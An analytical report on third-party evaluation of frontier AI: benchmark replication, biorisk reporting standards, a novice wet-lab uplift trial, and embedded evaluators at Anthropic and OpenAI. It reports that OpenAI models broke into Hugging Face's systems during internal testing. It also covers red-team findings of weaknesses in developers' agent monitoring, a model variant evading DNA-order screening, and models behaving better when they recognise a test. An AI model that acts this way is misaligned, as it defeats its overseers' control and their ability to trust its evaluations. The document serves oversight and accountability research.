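Outsiders can rerun the developer's questions, write new questions about the same skill, or run an outcome study, which measures what people manage to do with the model's help. Suppose a virologist who hopes to join the developer writes questions so obscure that almost any model would fail them, and the model scores 12%. A careful engineer who reruns the questions will also get 12%, and the result will look confirmed. The rerun would reveal a miscount, but only another virologist writing new questions could show that the original ones were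 unfair.

| Method | Faults it can catch | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the same questions | Miscounted scores, broken code, weak elicitation | Engineers with access to the questions and the model |
| New questions for the same skill | Biased, badly worded or leaked questions | Experts in the subject |
| Outcome study | A skill that matters less in practice than the scores suggest | Experts to choose the tasks, and staff to run a trial |

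An outcome study replaces the test's materials altogether, so it isn't strictly a replication. Experts still need to choose realistic tasks, but much of the marking can rely on instruments. For example, whether a cell culture survives doesn't depend on what the experts expected.

Reruns are more informative when the outsider varies the conditions. OpenAI gave its o3 model an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question had one correct option. The model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later asked both models to select every correct option, which is much harder, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). The easier format may have hidden o3's progress because both models were already near the highest score it could usefully measure. An exact rerun of OpenAI's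 test would presumably have found no difference either. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it.

Repeats of any kind are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. That party was usually someone outside the developer, so the larger problem in this collection is that hardly anyone checks anyone else's scores. The collection draws on public leaderboards, which seldom include private tests of dangerous skills. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those gaps may come from chance or different settings.

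*The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 developers' reports on open-weight models, found that only eight included any third-party evaluation and that 22 copied at least some of the scores for rival models from other reports. Independent checks of the strongest models arrive weeks or months after release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026).

### What stops outsiders from repeating a test

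The simplest obstacle to repeating a test is an unreported setting. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed for a rerun, such as the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. In 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of these details and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them.

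Developers have safety reasons to withhold test questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that reports on biological tests can draw attention to ways of misusing AI. It separates what developers should tell the public from what they should disclose more narrowly. An outside virologist who sees only the public information could then learn that a test exists but be unable to repeat it.

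Outsiders may also lack the right version of the model. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI supplied a variant with no trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. One task was to design genetic sequences that would get past the checks DNA suppliers make on orders. The variant set a record by reliably finding a known but impractical method of evading one commercial system. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task, so an evaluator who had only that version would have recorded a zero and learned nothing about the underlying ability.

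SecureBio had run into this limit with the previous model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI switched off its external filters for those tests but left the model's own refusals in place. On a set of protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. SecureBio also had access to the model for only one week, from 2 to 9 April 2026. That was long enough for many automated runs and for three biologists to spend about 22 hours questioning the model, but far too short for a laboratory trial.

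The precautions that protect a good test also make it harder to repeat. SecureBio keeps some tasks to itself and uses them to check whether a model has trained on the rest. It gives developers only summary scores on its private tests, not the solutions, so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks. A second biosecurity group that doubted SecureBio's findings would have to ask SecureBio for the material or write its own.

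### A standard for what developers report

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025), a review for Epoch AI, covered the biological tests of eight developers. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any. The other four had published so little about their private tests that Ho and Berg had to take the results largely on trust.

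A threshold in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 shows the difficulty. Anthropic had run a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. The internet group's baseline was 25%, and Anthropic would consider the additional risk significant if the model multiplied performance by five, to 125%. Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether scores above 100% were possible, because Anthropic had published neither the range of scores nor the marking scheme.

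*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should report so that outsiders can interpret a chemical or biological benchmark. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as the threat a test addresses, its questions and grading, the elicitation, the scores of human experts and the evidence behind the conclusion. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report.

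STREAM rates only the reporting of a test, so a developer could earn full marks for a badly flawed test by describing it fully enough for readers to see the flaws. Checking whether a report gives the number of questions or the exact model version takes much less expertise than judging the questions, so the standard lets specialists spend their time on the parts that need them. But McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow replication if the test or the model version is private.

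In October 2025, Reed and colleagues scored three reports that predated the standard, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of 23 criteria, and none met the other seven. No single test came close to that combined total:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
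| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the developers gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the evidence that would have changed their conclusions. Someone repeating the tests would want the elicitation details most. The three scorers had all helped write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finishing. The scores cover reports from spring 2025, and the scorers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

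### Novices in a laboratory

Ho and Berg also noted that developers' uplift studies, including Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and one for Meta's Llama 3, were often text-based. Such studies can show whether a model helps people write a better plan, but not whether they could carry it out in a laboratory.

The research group Active Site tested this directly in summer 2025. As reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little or no laboratory experience were randomly divided into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The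 main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had expected AI to more than double the success rate. Instead, four of 77 people succeeded with AI and five of 76 without it, a difference that chance easily explains. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

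This is weak evidence that AI made no difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also well over a year old, so the trial can't show what current ones would do.

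The trial had ties to developers. Its funders were Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication and advised on the design. Staff from six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, helped with design and operations. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

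Blinding limited how much these ties could affect the results. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level. They made this change before learning who was in which group, so they didn't know whom it would benefit.

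Blinding can't correct a poor choice of tasks. Someone who wanted a reassuring result could choose tasks so difficult that almost everyone failed. Nothing suggests that Hong and colleagues did this on purpose, since their plan assumed much higher success rates and the low rates made their trial less useful.

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to an account by one of its senior authors for METR (2026), compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. The author describes skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, because four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Since no developer is likely to delay every release for a study this long, the author proposes laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether developers are still interpreting the quicker benchmarks correctly. This would work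 only for models whose safeguards the developer can tighten after release, which rules out open-weight models.

### A field where checking is cheap

Cryptographers can check some claims much faster. SIKE was a candidate US standard for exchanging encryption keys, meant to withstand quantum computers. In July 2022, Castryck and Decru showed in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* how to recover its secret keys. Their program broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers publicly acknowledged that the scheme was insecure.

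The designers didn't have to trust Castryck and Decru, because they could follow the mathematics and run the attack themselves. Researchers who announce an attack may want attention, but that doesn't affect whether the attack works. If Active Site had instead reported that AI tripled novices' success, sceptics would have needed another laboratory, 150 more novices and eight more weeks to check the result.

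Before this, SIKE had survived more than four years of expert review, starting when its designers submitted it to the US standards agency in late 2017. Many reviewers may all miss a flaw, even one that is easy to confirm once someone finds it.

### Why two evaluators can count for less than two

Suppose two evaluators each have a 60% chance of finding a given fault. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 84%. If they have identical blind spots, the second finds only what the first already found, and the chance stays at 60%.

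Real evaluators fall somewhere in between. Let *s* be the share of faults on which the second evaluator simply reaches the same result as the first, while on the rest they are independent. Then:

chance that at least one finds the fault = 0.84 − 0.24*s*

If *s* is a half, the chance is 72%. About 1.4 independent evaluators of the same skill would reach the same chance, so the second evaluator adds less than half of what an independent one would.

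A weaker evaluator from elsewhere can therefore be the better second choice. If their successes are independent of the first evaluator's, they need to find only 30% of the faults to raise the chance to 72%. In virology, this evaluator might be a biologist from a neighbouring field or a laboratory technician who has never worked on AI. If they would find less than 30% of the faults, the second virologist adds more despite the overlap.

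The research on biological risk shows how easily such overlap arises. Luca Righetti co-wrote STREAM, the October scoring and the Active Site trial, and gave feedback on Epoch AI's review. Jasper Götting and Lennart Justen helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, gave feedback on the same review, and sat on the trial's adjudication committee, which decided who had taken part fully enough to count in one of the analyses. The three probably improved all of this work, and nothing suggests that they introduced an error. But if they were wrong about which laboratory skills matter most, several apparently separate pieces of evidence could share the mistake.

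An outcome study can expose an error that a whole field shares. The experts who expected AI to more than double novices' success could have reviewed one another's reasoning without noticing the error. After they saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

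### Graders built from experts' judgements

When there are too few experts to mark every answer, evaluators can train software to copy their marking. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes how the organisation Forum AI does this. Senior experts explain their judgments of particular AI answers, and a small team turns their reasoning into written standards. Other experts then use the standards to label a set of answers, and engineers adjust an AI grader until its labels match those experts' labels about as closely as the experts' labels match one another, or until it stops improving.

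Forum AI tested its graders on news reporting. It measured agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It compared the grader with the experts' consensus using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the grader applies a label wrongly or misses a case that deserves it. Forum AI reports two figures for source quality.

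| Judgement | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Grader against experts' consensus (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of sources | 0.83 and 0.69 | 0.81 and 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The two measures use different scales, so the higher F1 scores don't mean that the grader was better than the experts. The grader did much better than general-purpose models that Forum AI hadn't adjusted to the experts' labels. But Forum AI was testing its own product, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for virology.

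Such a grader would make reruns much easier, since an engineer could mark thousands of answers without calling on a virologist each time. However, Forum AI spent several hundred hours interviewing experts across its subjects, and most of the people who labelled the answers had not helped write the standards. It might be hard to find separate groups of experts for these two tasks in virology. The grader would also miss whatever its experts missed, so two evaluators who used it would not be giving independent opinions.

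Models do worse at judging research. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested in *TASTE* whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic explains that its Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and safety researchers scored them. The team kept 92 pairs on which the researchers' preferences were clear. It estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time, while the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

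With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model's score is only just distinguishable from guessing. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of whether models can recognise sound research, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals and scores from the original peer reviewers. A test of that size would cut the margin for guessing from about 10 percentage points to 3.

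Forum AI's graders learned from experts' labels on a narrower task than the one in TASTE, so TASTE doesn't show that they would fail. But deciding whether a virology test measures the right skill means judging a research design, which is closer to the task in TASTE than to marking answers against a rubric. For now, a grader could mark the answers to a new virology test, but a virologist would still have to decide whether the test was worth running.

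## Outside evaluators working inside the developer

Some questions about AI depend on evidence that exists only inside the company developing it. For example, to work out how much AI is speeding up a developer's research, evaluators have to see its internal records and talk to its researchers. To get this evidence, developers and evaluators turned in 2026 to embedded assessments, in which the evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to its staff, systems and documents.

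Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models over the internet, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release. The danger also depends on safeguards that outsiders can't see, such as whether the company monitors every use of a model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. OpenAI was still testing its models internally when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so a test of the finished product would have come too late.

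An evaluator on site can also ask the people responsible about a surprising result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the GovAI paper, adds that developers can protect secrets better in their own offices than over a remote connection. Bank supervisors, food inspectors and the resident inspectors at nuclear plants already work on site.

### From a three-week pilot to two pledges

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The GovAI paper calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

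The next one followed the Hugging Face incident. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

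In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised much more. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Employee-like access is a demanding standard, because employees can usually talk to their colleagues without asking permission and read at least some of their internal messages.

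### Measuring the speed of Anthropic's research

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, a subject whose only practitioners work for developers. An outside virologist may be hard to find, but the only outsiders with recent experience of training Anthropic's models are former employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's arrangements with Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for a total of about 28 person-weeks, compared with three in the March pilot. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

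According to Brinsa, METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied. In that respect, its work was closer to reviewing the company's data than to replicating its tests.

The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score had risen before and after October 2025:

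speed-up = yearly rise since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before October 2025

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

At 1.9 times the old speed, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Changing those assumptions produced the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

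METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, so including those models would distort the comparison.

METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If research is going twice as fast as before, AI would be adding about 0.8 years of progress at the old pace each year, or about 0.3 years if the true speed-up is only 1.4 times.

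Anthropic's researchers knew the work best, but even they disagreed on how much of the acceleration came from AI. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher can prepare ten experiments in a day and still wait weeks for a training run. METR also had internal records, so it could compare the staff's impressions with measurements.

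One member of the evaluation team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they just found what they expected. METR also disclosed that not every member agreed with the final estimate.

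### What a reader can check

METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used it for a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

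Readers can check some of the reasoning about the index and compare the scores of released models with public results. But they have to trust Anthropic's scores for unreleased models and METR's reading of the redacted evidence. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump, with the same rate before and after it. The unreleased internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the evidence that best distinguishes the two explanations.

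Redaction can also unintentionally bias the published case. If the results most useful to rivals also show the fastest progress, removing them will make the acceleration look less certain than it did to METR. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case was stronger than the public one. But METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

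Outside evaluators can report on a developer's systems without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report assessed whether agents might escape the companies' control, a subject that probably involves fewer commercial secrets than how to make a model improve faster.

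Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also narrowed METR's scope by dropping a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR had not reached a conclusion on the subject, so readers know that the check didn't take place but not what it would have shown.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, while the acceleration assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company had given six METR employees equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can still require redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions.

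Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face. SecureBio knows virology, but someone else would need to judge the tests it has already helped Anthropic build.

Accenture's work is broader. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which will include testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Many details of how the partnership would operate were still undecided when it was announced in September.

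OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans for a team of six to spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. The team will look for signs of this in training, tests and OpenAI's everyday use of the models, and ask whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will search for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

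The other two projects are narrower. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models and has Anthropic as an investor, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the Goodfire project looks a lot like contract work, because the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

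| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data | Each assessment has an agreed subject; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Access | METR had internal records and interviews for the acceleration study, and later use of internal tools | Selected models, records and systems |
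| Redaction | Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the acceleration study | OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information |
| What employees say | METR published remarks by unnamed researchers, subject to redaction | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof |
| Payment | None to METR, apart from free use of models; Anthropic pays Accenture | None to Transluce, apart from computing power, equipment and workspace |

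As written, OpenAI's terms on redaction look somewhat better. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company on behalf of its parent foundation's board. That committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

However, Transluce has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that an internal model was deceptive but a released one was not, the committee would learn about both models, but the public would learn only about the released one. The restriction covers the models that outsiders have the fewest other ways to study. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

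OpenAI's rule about what employees tell evaluators could matter even more. Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo over lunch that the company skipped a safety check. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the company calls attestation, or Apollo establishes it another way, perhaps from records. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm the remark, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

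Employees are less likely to make a remark if they know that management may have to confirm it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list, even if the employee approached Apollo first. An employee with a complaint about a manager would have good reason not to approach Apollo. OpenAI's rules could keep safety concerns inside the company, as happened at Boeing, where some of the FAA's representatives raised concerns only internally.

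### What the evaluators asked for

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluation. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for organisations that hope to do these assessments, among them Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, though all signed in a personal capacity. The letter sets out five minimum conditions:

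- Evaluators are meaningfully independent, with full editorial control.
- Developers embed several organisations with relevant expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the developer's staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak to the developer's board without a filter.
- Developers cannot retaliate over unflattering findings, and the funding does not depend on the developer's goodwill.
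- Access matches that of the developer's own highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The third condition would allow redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" is much wider. Anthropic says it used this right to withhold confidential information that could help rivals move faster, which may well count as protecting intellectual property. But under the Forum's terms, METR could have challenged a redaction made for a purpose not listed in the condition.

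Anthropic has a deal with Accenture, which helps companies and governments use AI. The Forum would rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, so Accenture's suitability depends partly on how much of its AI work involves Anthropic's products.

OpenAI falls short of the access condition, according to its assessors. Transluce says it doesn't have access comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI will show it internal tests and the models' unedited written reasoning. The acceleration assessment probably didn't fully meet the condition either, because Anthropic could decline METR's requests and dropped one planned check. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

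### Visits or a permanent presence

The GovAI paper argues that outside evaluators should stay at developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Models and safeguards change so quickly that a report on last spring's system may contain little that applies to today's. Where a permanent presence isn't yet possible, it suggests regular visits and extra investigations after serious incidents as a stopgap.

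Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose a fault lasts four weeks and evaluators make one six-week visit a year. If the timing is random, the chance that they are there for any part of the fault is:

(6 + 4) ÷ 52 = 19%

Four three-week visits, spread evenly over the year, would raise the chance that evaluators are present during the fault to 54%. A permanent team would always be present, though it could still overlook the fault. Visiting evaluators can also find some past faults in the developer's records, so a permanent team's advantage is largest for faults that leave little trace.

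For finding long-lasting faults, being on site matters less than knowing where to look. The classifier gap that Anthropic disclosed in August had lasted eleven months, so one six-week visit a year would almost certainly have overlapped with it, but evaluators would have found it only if they had thought to examine that classifier.

A permanent team could also check whether fixes work. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week exercise. They tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. The two organizations have tentatively agreed to another assessment of the monitoring, which could show whether the fixes worked.

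Evaluators who stay for years may grow fond of the people they assess. Gyges considered METR too close to Anthropic even before the company offered it desks in the office. Studies of American auditors found that quality declined little over a five-year term with one client, though auditors have much stronger legal protection than METR. METR's objections to Anthropic's risk reports have become sharper as the two have worked together, which is mildly reassuring. But Anthropic's models also became more capable during that time, so METR had more to object to.

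Friendly contact with staff also has advantages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator who kept a distance from the staff would lose much of the benefit of working inside the developer. Rules on job discussions and close personal ties can remove some of the worst conflicts of interest while letting evaluators get to know the staff.

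### Access, evidence and OpenAI's pledge

Even complete access wouldn't help an evaluator who didn't know what to look for. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to an EconoTimes article that draws on a TechCrunch report. In virology, an embedded evaluator would still have to come from the same small group of specialists. The GovAI paper's minimum programme covers monitoring, security controls on AI agents, and whether models follow their developers' intentions, all of which AI experts can assess without knowing biology.

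Evaluations done inside a company are harder to repeat than those done outside it. Another evaluator can't rerun METR's acceleration study from the public report. But Anthropic could admit a second organisation and give it the same records without telling it what METR concluded. If the two reached the same conclusion, readers would have better evidence than they would from a longer report by METR alone, even with the same redactions.

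Critics of OpenAI's programme mainly objected that it was too narrow. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages, where a worried engineer might have raised a problem that never reached a formal report. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

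Mowshowitz accepts that the programme may fulfil OpenAI's commitment, under a White House agreement with AI companies, to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge. This seems right, because an evaluator who needs permission to speak to most of the staff does not have employee-like access. The pilot could still become the first step toward keeping the pledge, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

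### Why developers set limits

Developers have reasonable grounds for some of these limits. Anthropic explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could learn methods at one that would be valuable to the other. The GovAI paper suggests that developers could supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take off site.

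Attackers may also target evaluators to get at developers' secrets. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. This risk is a better reason to have evaluators examine the evidence on the developer's computers than to deny them access to it.

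Assessments also take employees' time and may uncover misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits or bad publicity. The public has little reason to sympathise with the concern about misconduct coming to light. The GovAI paper recommends agreeing in advance how to handle legal demands for disclosure, and letting developers redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

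According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If faster progress is dangerous, hiding those details may reduce the danger, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered without seeing what Anthropic removed.

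Someone trustworthy could see the full evidence without publishing it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will do this for Transluce's report, although the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees the company. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the complete version of METR's assessment, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Congress has no stake in Anthropic's success, but it would need its own experts to interpret the records, and most people with the relevant experience work for Anthropic or its competitors.

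## Who chooses, pays and admits the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded evaluators and decide what those evaluators can see. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer doesn't pay them. Reformers want someone other than the developer to choose and pay evaluators, and the best evidence that this can work comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

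### Shopping for a lenient judge

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they sold. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) mentions a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

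An AI developer could shop around for a lenient evaluator without asking anyone to lie. If one of three firms that test for dangerous virology skills puts little effort into elicitation because its staff honestly believe attackers would do the same, its tests will produce the lowest scores. If developers keep hiring that firm, it will grow while its stricter rivals lose work, and most tests will become lenient without anyone changing a finding.

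### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experiment on this problem is by Duflo and colleagues, who worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

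The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
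- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. The old reports were especially bad on airborne particles, where auditors put only 7% of readings above the limit, while the rechecks put 59% above it.

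Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator saves its harshest penalties for these plants, so they had good reason to respond. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. An honest report on an AI model would probably have less effect if nobody had the power to act on it.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where someone other than the plant had chosen and paid them. This is encouraging for fields with few experts, because it suggests that the same people can report more honestly when their incentives change. In DeAngelo's terms, the new system probably made auditors more likely both to find faults and to report them, since auditors who skipped the measurements under the old system could not have found a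 fault to report.

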